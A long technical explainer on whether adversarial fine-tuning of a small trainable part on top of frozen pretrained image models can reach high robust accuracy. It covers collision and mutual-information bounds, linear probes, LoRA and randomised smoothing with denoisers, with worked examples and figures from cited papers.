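# Frozen non-robust features and the limits of lightweight adversarial fine-tuning

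## What does it mean to say that frozen features cap robust accuracy?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly despite such alterations. The most successful practical defence so far is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. This takes a lot of computation because each step requires a new attack on the current model and usually updates every weight in the network.

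Lightweight adversarial fine-tuning starts from a large network already trained on ordinary images, freezes the pretrained weights, and trains only a small set of added or selected parameters on attacked images. But ordinary training gives almost no protection against attacks. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a standardly trained ViT-B, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and passes them as vectors through 12 blocks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 98.65% of the test images correctly without an attack and 0.00% under attack. The open question is whether a small trainable part can make such a network robust while the pretrained weights stay frozen.

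### Attacks, budgets and scores

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier assigns an image x to its true class c, another image z is an adversarial example for x when z is a valid image, lies within distance ε of x, and is assigned to a class other than c. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ for a perturbation δ. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget of 8/255 in the ViT-B test above let the attacker change every value by up to eight steps.

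Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Since leaving an image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Evaluators can't try every perturbation, so they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. PGD-20 does this twenty times. Because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

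The bound can be loose. Croce and Hein traced this to two problems with PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of its loss function vanishes when the model is extremely confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. For one published defence, dividing the model's outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness without changing any of its decisions. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with two attacks of a different design, one of which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10% for 13 models, so PGD and AutoAttack scores for the same model are not interchangeable.

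### Training with part of the network frozen

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem: an inner maximisation finds the perturbation that hurts the model most, and an outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that worst-case error. Hua, Gu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, adapted the formula to fine-tuning by splitting the parameters into a frozen part θ and a trainable part θ̂:

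min over θ̂ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ ∪ θ̂) ]

Here L is the loss (the training error) on image x with label y, and E is the average over the data. Freezing restricts only the outer problem. The attack still targets the whole network and can exploit any weakness in the frozen layers or the new parts. In full fine-tuning, θ is empty and θ̂ contains every weight.

Mądry and colleagues also distinguished how well the min-max problem is solved from how small the error can get at the solution. For a given attacker, they wrote, the attainable error depends entirely on the classifier's architecture. Once some weights are frozen, it also depends on the values of those weights. The cap refers to this added dependence.

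### Robust and non-robust features

The most influential explanation of why pretrained weights are fragile comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they give the following definitions.

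- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the attacker: the average of the smallest value of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is at least some γ > 0.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails that test for every γ, even γ = 0.

Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.5 on clean images and that an attacker can lower it by 0.8 on each one. The feature helps on clean images, but under attack the average falls to −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong class on average.

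Ordinary training rewards a feature for predicting the label, whether or not the feature survives perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment in which they added a small perturbation to each training image so that a standard model assigned it to another class t, and then labelled the image t. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained only on it did well on the original, untouched test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained model relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy.

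In a trained network, the natural candidates for f are the units of the last layer before the classifier. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, use "feature" in this sense and found that robust and non-robust features overlap. They trained a classifier on data where only non-robust features predicted the label, then tested it on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt so that only robust features were informative. It reached 21–23% accuracy on the images rebuilt with robust models, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was only 11–14% in a stricter control where the robust features pointed to the wrong label during training, though Springer and colleagues treat this as a lower bound. On their reading, many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. If that holds for large pretrained models, the non-robust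 features are not a separate set of units, and a later layer could not switch them off without also losing useful information.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may also arise in ways other than through non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit no predictive feature, only a blind spot in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are really useful, arguing that a model should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. For frozen networks, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because freezing preserves blind spots in the weights as well as fragile features.

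### Where the trainable part sits

Lightweight methods differ most in their position relative to the backbone, the pretrained network below its final classification layer.

A linear probe is a new output layer trained on the backbone's frozen features. ViT-B represents each image as 768 numbers, so a probe for ten classes has 768 × 10 weights and 10 offsets, or 7,690 trainable numbers. Training the probe changes how the features are weighted but not the features themselves.

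Adapters are small modules inserted between the backbone's frozen layers. The design in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) passes a layer's output through a narrow bottleneck, expands it and adds the result to the original signal through a skip connection. Other methods train only the network's bias terms, or only the scale and shift of each normalisation layer, which total about 0.04 million parameters in a ViT-B. Prompts are extra trainable vectors that join the sequence of image patches, so the frozen layers process them along with the image. In *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022), 50 prompts at the first transformer layer add 0.038 million parameters to a ViT-B, and 50 new ones at every layer add 0.46 million, or 0.53% of the model. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), a survey, classes both versions as internal prompting. In both, the prompts enter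 after the patch embedding, the network's first layer, which turns patches into vectors, so they don't change that layer's output for the image.

An input filter or denoiser g processes the image before it reaches the backbone, so the prediction becomes f(g(x)) for a frozen classifier f. Trying to clean an attacked image this way is called adversarial purification. A filter changes the input to the first frozen layer, which modules later in the network cannot do.

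LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, belongs inside the backbone and needs a closer look, because it makes the size of a correction easy to calculate. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it for language models. They keep a pretrained matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns frozen and add the product of two thin trainable matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

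h = W₀x + BAx

Here r is the rank. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network. The update has r(d + k) trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues also multiply the added term by a constant, which does not affect this count. For one 768×768 matrix at rank 32, the update has 32 × 1,536 = 49,152 trainable numbers, about 8.3% of the 589,824 in the full matrix.

The same formula gives 122,880 numbers for each of the two 768×3,072 matrices in a ViT-B block, about 5.2% of its entries. Adapting these two and three attention matrices in all 12 blocks takes 4.72 million numbers, about 5.5% of the network. Yuan and colleagues give the same count for their LoRA baseline.

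The parameter count understates the restriction. At rank 32, the correction BAx can change a layer's 768-dimensional output along at most 32 independent directions, and it does not respond to 736 independent input directions. Raising the rank loosens this restriction but adds trainable parameters. At rank 384 the update has as many parameters as the matrix it modifies, and at rank 768 it has twice as many and can turn W₀ into any matrix of the same shape. Hu and colleagues note that applying LoRA to all weight matrices and training the biases roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning once r reaches the rank of the pretrained matrices.

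An update that changes few weights need not have low rank. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) run one epoch of adversarial training to find the roughly 5% of existing weights with the largest gradients. They then train those weights and freeze the rest, without adding any parameters. LoRA's rank limit does not apply to this update.

### The cap, and three ways to fall short

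The cap is the highest robust accuracy that any setting of θ̂ can reach when the frozen weights θ, the kind of trainable part and the budget ε are all fixed. The same frozen ViT-B therefore has one cap under a linear probe and another, possibly much higher, under rank-32 LoRA. The claim that frozen non-robust features cap robust accuracy means that this maximum is well below what the same architecture could reach if every weight were trainable.

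Neither maximum is directly observable. A training run produces one setting of θ̂, and its true robust accuracy is only a lower bound on the cap.

The same weakness affects the usual baseline, the score of full adversarial fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report that their sparse method beat full fine-tuning on ViT-B under all four attacks they used, while training 3.6% of the parameters. Full fine-tuning could have reached the same network by leaving the other weights unchanged, so its run must have fallen short of its best possible result. Comparing against that run therefore gives little information about how far the cap lies below what full training could achieve.

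A low score from a lightweight method has three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

Frozen features impose a **representation limit** when they have lost information that a robust decision needs. For a module after the backbone, the clearest case is a collision, in which an attacker can perturb a cat image and a dog image, each within its budget, so that the backbone maps both to the same features. Any output layer, however large, must then get at least one of the two wrong. If disjoint pairs like this cover a share p of the data, robust accuracy on top of those features cannot exceed 1 − p/2. Finding such collisions, or proving that they must exist, is stronger evidence of a limit than failing to train a bigger output layer, since the training may be at fault. The limit applies only to modules that cannot affect the layer where the information is lost. LoRA of sufficient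 rank on that layer can rewrite it, so the frozen values set no ceiling there. Where the limit does apply, the remedy is to change the backbone's weights or start from a network pretrained on adversarial examples.

Robust accuracy may be capped because the trainable part is too small to express the correction, even if the frozen features contain the necessary information. Mądry and colleagues saw the equivalent in whole networks trained against PGD. Small networks that could classify clean digits accurately collapsed into predicting a single class, and the error on attacked images fell as the networks grew. A lightweight method can be tested for this limit by enlarging the trainable module, with the frozen weights and training recipe unchanged, and checking whether robust accuracy climbs towards that of a network with nothing frozen. If a rank-32 matrix poorly approximates the weight change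 made by full fine-tuning, that shows only that one known solution is out of reach, because a different low-rank solution may exist.

In a **training shortfall**, a good setting of θ̂ exists but the optimiser did not find it. One better run with the same frozen weights, module and evaluation attack is enough to prove this. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually clear example. Full adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary pretrained models at a constant perturbation budget ε sometimes ended with accuracy close to random guessing. Starting with no perturbation and gradually raising ε to the same target restored much of the clean accuracy and, on the hardest tasks, robust accuracy as well. No features were frozen and no small module was used, so neither can explain the original failure.

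A single run can also reveal a training shortfall. A classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, and no perturbation can lower that score. Any method with a trainable output layer can represent this classifier, so the method's cap on robust accuracy is at least 10% on CIFAR-10. If such a method scores below 10% under attack, a better setting of its trainable parameters exists, whatever the frozen features are like.

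## Can a new output layer be robust on top of frozen non-robust features?

A new output layer can be robust even when every frozen feature is non-robust. Robustness is impossible when inputs of different classes collide in the frozen features. Existing methods can prove collisions only in small networks, so how often they occur in large pretrained backbones is unknown.

### Collisions

φ(x) denotes the vector of frozen features of an input x. Two inputs u and v of different classes collide when an attacker can perturb them, each within the budget, into u′ and v′ with φ(u′) = φ(v′). No classifier on φ, whether a linear layer or a deep network, can then classify both u′ and v′ correctly.

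A small example shows how this happens. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.05y, where the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The frozen backbone computes a single feature:

a = x₁ + 20x₂

On clean data a equals 2y, so its sign always gives the right class. The attacker can shift a by 0.2 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.2, which is enough to reverse the sign. Even half the budget is enough to give both classes the same feature value. Lowering x₂ from 0.05 to −0.05 turns the positive input's feature into 1 − 1 = 0, and raising x₂ from −0.05 to 0.05 turns the negative input's feature into −1 + 1 = 0. Any classifier on a must get one of the two wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%. The sign of x₁ would classify the original inputs robustly, because under attack x₁ never drops below 0.8 for the positive class or rises above −0.8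 for the negative class.

In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) made this kind of argument exact for two-class datasets. They drew a graph with one node per input and joined two inputs of different classes whenever the attacker can perturb both into the same point. If q(u) is the probability that a classifier answers correctly on u under the worst perturbation, every joined pair must satisfy q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1. They also proved that for any set of probabilities satisfying these constraints, some classifier achieves it. The constraints apply to every classifier, including a network with no frozen layers.

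In *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) extended the graph to frozen features by joining two inputs whenever the attacker can give them the same feature vector φ. If all n inputs count equally and m is the largest number of joined pairs that can be chosen with no input in common, the best possible robust accuracy is 1 − m/n. The accuracy lost by freezing is the difference between this value and the one for the raw inputs. A backbone that maps different inputs to different feature vectors adds no joined pairs, so freezing it loses no accuracy by this measure.

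In the example, an attacker needs a budget of 1 to make the two raw inputs meet, because they differ by 2 in x₁ and each can move half the distance. In the frozen feature a, they differ by 4 and the attacker can move each value by 21 times the budget, so a budget of 4/42, or about 0.095, is enough.

Two common operations create collisions. A fully connected layer with fewer outputs than inputs ignores some directions of its input, so an attacker can move along those directions without changing the output. A ReLU replaces all negative values with zero. Activations that map different values to different outputs, such as the sigmoid, add no collisions.

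Bhagoji and colleagues measured these effects on small networks trained to separate two classes of handwritten digits or clothing images. Freezing the first linear layer of a three-layer network raised the lowest loss that any later classifier could reach, and freezing the first ReLU as well raised it significantly further. The next linear layer added little. Narrower layers raised this minimum loss more, while the first linear layer of a convolutional network, whose output has more dimensions than its input, had no effect.

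Their search can miss collisions, which makes the computed limit looser than the true one but still valid. An adaptation of PGD found far fewer collisions than their own algorithm, so a failed gradient search is weak evidence that a backbone has none. The method does not handle attention layers, which rules out vision transformers, and it is too slow for the much deeper networks now in use. A ViT-B reduces a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, to 768 features, so it must map some different inputs to the same features, but these need not be images of different classes that are close enough together for an attacker to exploit.

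### How fragile features combine into a robust layer

Now add a second frozen feature to the example:

b = x₁ − 20x₂

On clean data b is 0 for both classes, and the attacker can shift it by 4.2, just like a, so neither feature is robust. Their sum is a + b = 2x₁, which equals 2y on clean data and shifts by at most 0.4. A linear layer that outputs the sign of a + b therefore classifies every input correctly under every allowed perturbation.

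The attacker fails because any change to x₂ that raises a lowers b by the same amount, so the fragile part cancels in the sum. A classifier that ignored b would score just as well on clean data. b helps the output layer only because it changes with the attacker's perturbation of x₂.

This also works when the second feature is useful on clean data. Suppose we replace b with c = x₁ − 10x₂, which equals 0.5y on clean data and shifts by up to 2.2. Both a and c are then useful but non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. But a + 2c equals 3x₁, which shifts by up to 0.6 and has a clean magnitude of 3.

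Springer and colleagues assess the units of the last layer one at a time, but an output layer receives all of them together, so the number of non-robust units in a backbone does not determine how robust a new output layer can be. The entanglement they found makes it hard to switch off a fragile unit, but the output layer can still cancel the unit's fragile part using other units if they contain the same part in different proportions. Whether the 768 features of a real backbone allow this is an empirical question.

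### A limit based on mutual information

In a large network, exact collisions are difficult to find, and near-collisions alone do not rule out a robust classifier. If the attacker can bring two classes close together in feature space but cannot make them meet, such a classifier exists, though its output has to change steeply in the gap between them. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, count a feature as robust if an attacker can rarely move it by more than a set amount. They expect such features to yield a robust model only if the classifier on top is reasonably Lipschitz, meaning it does not magnify small changes too much.

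Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, object that this definition depends on scale, since dividing a feature by a large constant makes it look more robust. They use mutual information instead. I(X; φ(X)) measures how much the features reveal about the input, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), and rescaling the features does not change it. They define the representation vulnerability of φ as the most information an attacker can destroy:

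RV(φ) = max over X′ of [ I(X; φ(X)) − I(X′; φ(X′)) ]

X is a random input, and X′ is any version of it that the attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε. Subtracting RV(φ) from I(X; φ(X)) gives the worst-case mutual information I*, the information the features still carry about the input under the most damaging attack.

Their Theorem 3.4 assumes that all K classes are equally common. For any representation φ and any classifier on top of it, it gives

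robust accuracy ≤ (I* + ln 2) / ln K

A classifier's error under attack equals its error on the worst distribution X′ that the attacker can create. The classifier sees X′ only through φ(X′), so it gets at most I(X′; φ(X′)) nats of information about the label. Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from partial information, then limits how often it can pick the right one of K equally likely labels.

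For 10 classes, ln K is about 2.30. A worst-case mutual information of 0.5 nats allows at most 1.19/2.30, or about 52%, robust accuracy, and 1 nat allows at most about 74%. From about 1.61 nats upward, the bound is at least 100% and sets no limit. It is also loose when no information is left, since it allows 30% while guessing yields 10%. For two classes, the bound is at least 100% whatever the features are, so it sets no limit even for the collision in the example above.

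The threshold of 1.61 nats is low. A frozen backbone is deterministic, so the mutual information between an input and its features equals the entropy of the feature vectors, and five equally likely vectors have an entropy of 1.61 nats. On a test set of 10,000 different images, Theorem 3.4 would give no limit unless an attacker pushed most of the images onto a handful of shared feature vectors.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report limits well below 100% on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, the estimated worst-case information and the accuracy under PGD were both close to zero for ordinarily trained networks, and the information estimate gives a limit of about 30%. For adversarially trained networks, the limits were about 75% and the measured accuracies were around 50%. The highest worst-case information estimate among these networks was 1.08 nats, for a DenseNet121, which gives a limit of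 77.0%.

These limits are estimates, not proofs. Zhu and colleagues trained an auxiliary network to detect the dependence between inputs and features, and used PGD to search for the attack that weakened it most. The limit is too low if the auxiliary network misses information, and too high if PGD misses stronger attacks. They also treated the network's ten output scores as the representation, whereas a new output layer would receive the features from which the network computes those scores. Those features contain at least as much information as the scores, so the limit for a replaced output layer is at least as high and possibly much higher.

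The bound gives no limit at an early layer that loses no information. If φ sends different inputs to different feature vectors, the information left after an attack equals the entropy of the attacked images, which stays high because small perturbations cannot make thousands of different photographs identical. The pair (a, b) in the example is a layer of this kind, since the two values determine x₁ and x₂ exactly. Zhu and colleagues compared individual neurons in the second convolutional layer of a small network and found that they were visibly more vulnerable after ordinary training than after adversarial training. They write that this result "does not prohibit a robust downstream model" for lower-layer neurons, but they expect the vulnerability to become a bottleneck in higher layers, where the difference between the two versions is more distinct.

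### What changes when the new layer is linear

A linear probe is much more restricted than an arbitrary classifier. With two classes, each class has a set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from its inputs. A perfectly robust classifier exists if the two sets do not overlap. A perfectly robust linear layer also needs a flat boundary between the sets, so their convex hulls (each set with the space between its points filled in) must not overlap either.

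Suppose that under attack, a single frozen feature z stays between −1 and 1 for the negative class, between 2 and 3 for half of the positive class, and between −3 and −2 for the other half. A classifier that checks whether the absolute value of z exceeds 1.5 is always right. A linear layer on z can only place one threshold, so at best it misclassifies half of the positive class and reaches 75% accuracy if the classes are equally common. The feature contains enough information for a robust decision, but the linear layer lacks the capacity to use it.

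Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved two theorems about a linear layer W on top of frozen features φ(x), so that f(x) = Wφ(x). Both use the largest distance an attacker can move an input's features, max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂. The average of this distance over a dataset is the backbone's adversarial sensitivity score.

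Their Theorem 1 limits the difference between the loss under attack and the loss on clean inputs. If the loss changes by at most C₁ times any change in the model's output and never exceeds C₂, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over n sampled inputs,

L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · ‖W‖ · (sensitivity score) + C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

For the usual cross-entropy loss, C₁ is 2, and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. The formula gives a reason to keep the output weights small. In one test with a backbone adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100, penalising large weights reduced the loss difference on CIFAR-10 from 0.74 to 0.46.

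Theorem 2 concerns a single input x that the model assigns to class y. The prediction cannot change under attack if, for every allowed δ,

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f_y(x) − f_j(x)| / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

The right-hand side is the distance from the clean feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. If the attacker cannot move the features that far in any direction, the attack cannot change the prediction.

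Both theorems guarantee robustness when the features barely move. Neither proves that a linear layer fails when they move a lot, because the features may move parallel to the boundary. In the worked example, the clean feature vector (a, b) = (2, 0) lies 1.41 from the boundary a + b = 0, and the attacker can move it by up to 5.66. The condition in Theorem 2 fails by a factor of four, yet the layer is perfectly robust.

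The experiments by Nern and colleagues show the same looseness. With the CIFAR-100 backbone and a linear layer trained for CIFAR-10, the model classified 42.2% of test images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it was robust. For the loss, the sensitivity score was about 12 to 55 times the quantity it bounds, depending on the datasets. All their backbones were adversarially pretrained, so these experiments test how well existing robustness transfers to a new task.

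A high score was still a useful warning sign. A backbone adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 2.75 on a set of scene photographs, where a linear layer kept 85.3% robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the score rose to 53.2 and the linear layer's robust accuracy fell to 0%, while full fine-tuning on clean images gave 63.5%. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, however, a linear layer retained more robustness than full fine-tuning on all three tasks. Hua and colleagues also found that a linear probe on an adversarially pretrained backbone sometimes beat full fine-tuning.

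### When clean pretraining leaves the next layer exposed

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a theorem about frozen non-robust features, though in a simplified model. Each input is a mixture of d hidden signals, only about k of them active at a time, plus a little noise. A two-layer network learns its hidden layer during pretraining, and that layer then stays frozen while a new last layer learns a different task from clean data. The attacker's budget limits the total length of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel.

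Their Proposition 6.1 shows that a hidden layer can minimise the clean pretraining loss and still leave the new task's loss under attack above its clean loss by much more than the order of ε√k. The gap stays on the order of ε√k if the hidden layer minimises the adversarial pretraining loss and each hidden unit responds to only one signal, a property known as feature purification. Units that respond to several signals cause the damage because an active signal switches the unit on, and the attacker can then use that unit to inject signals that should have been absent.

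The proposition shows that at least one of the many hidden layers that minimise the clean loss is non-robust, but not that clean pretraining will select such a layer. It also assumes that the new last layer is trained on clean inputs, so it leaves open what adversarial training of that layer could achieve.

The worked example shows how much this second assumption matters. Because b is always 0 on clean data, clean training that starts from zero weights leaves b's weight at zero, and the layer predicts from the sign of a alone. An attacker can reverse that sign for every input, so robust accuracy is 0%. If the layer is instead trained on attacked inputs, with the same frozen features, it can learn to add b, which raises robust accuracy to 100%.

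### Adversarially trained layers on frozen features

Experiments by Zhu et al. and Xing et al. include this missing case. Both groups froze a network, trained a new classifier on top of it with adversarial examples, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. Zhu et al. used a small encoder, trained without labels, that turns each image into 64 numbers. Xing et al. used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and replaced its last layer.

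| Frozen network | New classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder (Zhu and colleagues) | Linear | 22.8% | 10.3% |
| Standard encoder | Two-layer | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Encoder trained to keep information under attack | Linear | 43.6% | 25.2% |
| Encoder trained to keep information under attack | Two-layer | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Standard ResNet-18 (Xing and colleagues) | Linear | 47.7% | 10.9% |
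| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Linear | 83.6% | 48.4% |

On standard features, both linear layers score barely above the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. Clean accuracy also falls far below the 95.5% that the same ResNet-18 reached with a last layer trained on clean images, although that model scored only 0.1% under attack. Replacing the frozen network with a robust one helps far more than any change to the layer on top.

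Zhu and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier cannot be found on the vulnerable representation, while Xing and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear layer's limited learning capacity. The encoder results suggest that limited capacity explains at least part of the shortfall, because going from one layer to two raised robust accuracy from 10.3% to 15.1% on the same frozen features. Zhu and colleagues tried no classifier larger than two layers, so their conclusion goes beyond what they tested. A larger classifier might have gained more, or it might have stalled near 15%.

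The theorems don't settle this either. The collision argument and Theorem 3.4 hold for any classifier or other module that works only from the frozen features, but nobody has used them to prove a limit on these features. The guarantees of Nern and colleagues apply only to a linear layer, and Proposition 6.1 applies only to a linear layer trained on clean data. A score near 10% for a linear probe on a standard backbone is therefore good evidence against linear probes. To extend that conclusion to every classifier, someone would have to find actual collisions in the features.

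## Can a frozen network be made robust without changing any of its weights?

A frozen network can be made robust, at least for some budgets, by putting a module in front of the backbone that keeps the attacker from reaching the collisions in its features. In the worked example, collisions in a = x₁ + 20x₂ limit every classifier on a to 50% robust accuracy. If a filter replaces x₂ with zero before the input reaches the backbone, the unchanged backbone computes a = x₁, whose sign is correct under every allowed attack.

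A fixed filter is enough here because the fragile direction is the same for every input. R-Adapt, another lightweight method, also uses a fixed input filter. Photographs have no single fragile direction to remove, and an attacker who knows the filter can attack it and the classifier together. Stronger attacks broke a series of defences that tried to clean images this way. The version that survived adds random noise to the image and comes with a proof of robustness.

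### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard robustness guarantee in 2019.

1. Make many copies of the image x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run f on each copy and let g(x) be the class with the most votes.
3. From the votes, compute a lower confidence bound on p, the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class.
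4. If p exceeds one half, no perturbation shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can change g's answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Perturbation length is Euclidean (ℓ₂), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.25, a 90% majority certifies a radius of 0.32, and a radius of 0.5 requires a 97.7% majority.

The proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of an attacked image x + δ, which form two Gaussian clouds with centres ‖δ‖ apart. The worst possible f splits the clouds with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so the attack lowers the winning probability from Φ(R/σ) to Φ((R − ‖δ‖)/σ). This is still above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Because the bound covers the worst possible f, it holds whatever the frozen weights are.

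Certified accuracy is the share of images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on g's robust accuracy, apart from a small failure probability that the evaluator sets (typically 0.1% per image). Certified accuracy can therefore refute a claimed ceiling on robust accuracy, whereas PGD accuracy can't because it is an upper bound.

### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

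The theorem applies to any f, but the radius is useless if f cannot recognise noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (*Denoised Smoothing*, 2020) smoothed a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and could certify only 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Placing a trained denoiser D in front of the network, so that the votes came from f(D(x + noise)), raised certified accuracy to 33% without changing any of f's weights.

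The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than finding or undoing the attack. Salman and colleagues first trained it to reconstruct clean images, then fine-tuned it so that the frozen classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean one. This fine-tuning left strange artefacts in the images but raised certified accuracy. A denoiser fine-tuned against other networks, without access to the frozen weights, still brought the ResNet-50 to 31% certified accuracy.

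In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did no training. They took a published diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and ran it once as the denoiser. They then passed the denoised image to BEiT, a large vision transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Certified accuracy on 1,000 test images was 71.1% at radius 0.5. The table gives certified ImageNet accuracy at three radii, using the best noise level for each.

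| Classifier | Trained for smoothing? | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, no denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | No | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 behind a trained denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | No | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter) | Yes | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| Best earlier networks trained for smoothing | Yes | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% |
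| Standard BEiT behind a diffusion model (Carlini and colleagues) | No | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

The comparison somewhat favors the frozen network, because BEiT was trained on more data than its rivals. At radius 3.0, the frozen network scores 13.1%, against 23.4% for the best network trained for smoothing. Carlini and colleagues suspect that, when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image.

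Their CIFAR-10 experiments give a direct estimate of the accuracy lost by freezing the classifier, since they kept the denoiser and compared each classifier before and after fine-tuning on denoised images. At radius 0.5, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a ViT-B from 63.0% to 65.5%, and that of a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55.7% to 63.8%. Both gains were far smaller than the gain from adding the denoiser. Better denoising can also help a frozen classifier. With noise of σ = 1.0, replacing the single denoising pass with a more elaborate sampler raised the frozen Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

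Later work has mostly moved away from a frozen classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, argue that the denoiser's errors shift images away from those the classifier was trained on. They retrain the classifier on the most damaging of these errors and claim a new best result on ImageNet. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, and they also update the classifier during training. They report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On ImageNet, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) adds LoRA updates to the query and value matrices of an otherwise frozen ViT-B and trains a new classification layer, with a diffusion denoiser in front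 of the network.

### Which budgets the certificates cover

A radius of 0.5 limits the total length of a perturbation, whereas most adversarial fine-tuning limits the change to each pixel value to 4/255 or 8/255. A certificate at radius 0.5 covers changing one value by half its full range. A 224×224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and if all of them change equally, the certificate covers a change of only about a third of one step out of 255. Changing each value by 8/255 makes a perturbation of length 12.2, far outside the certified radius.

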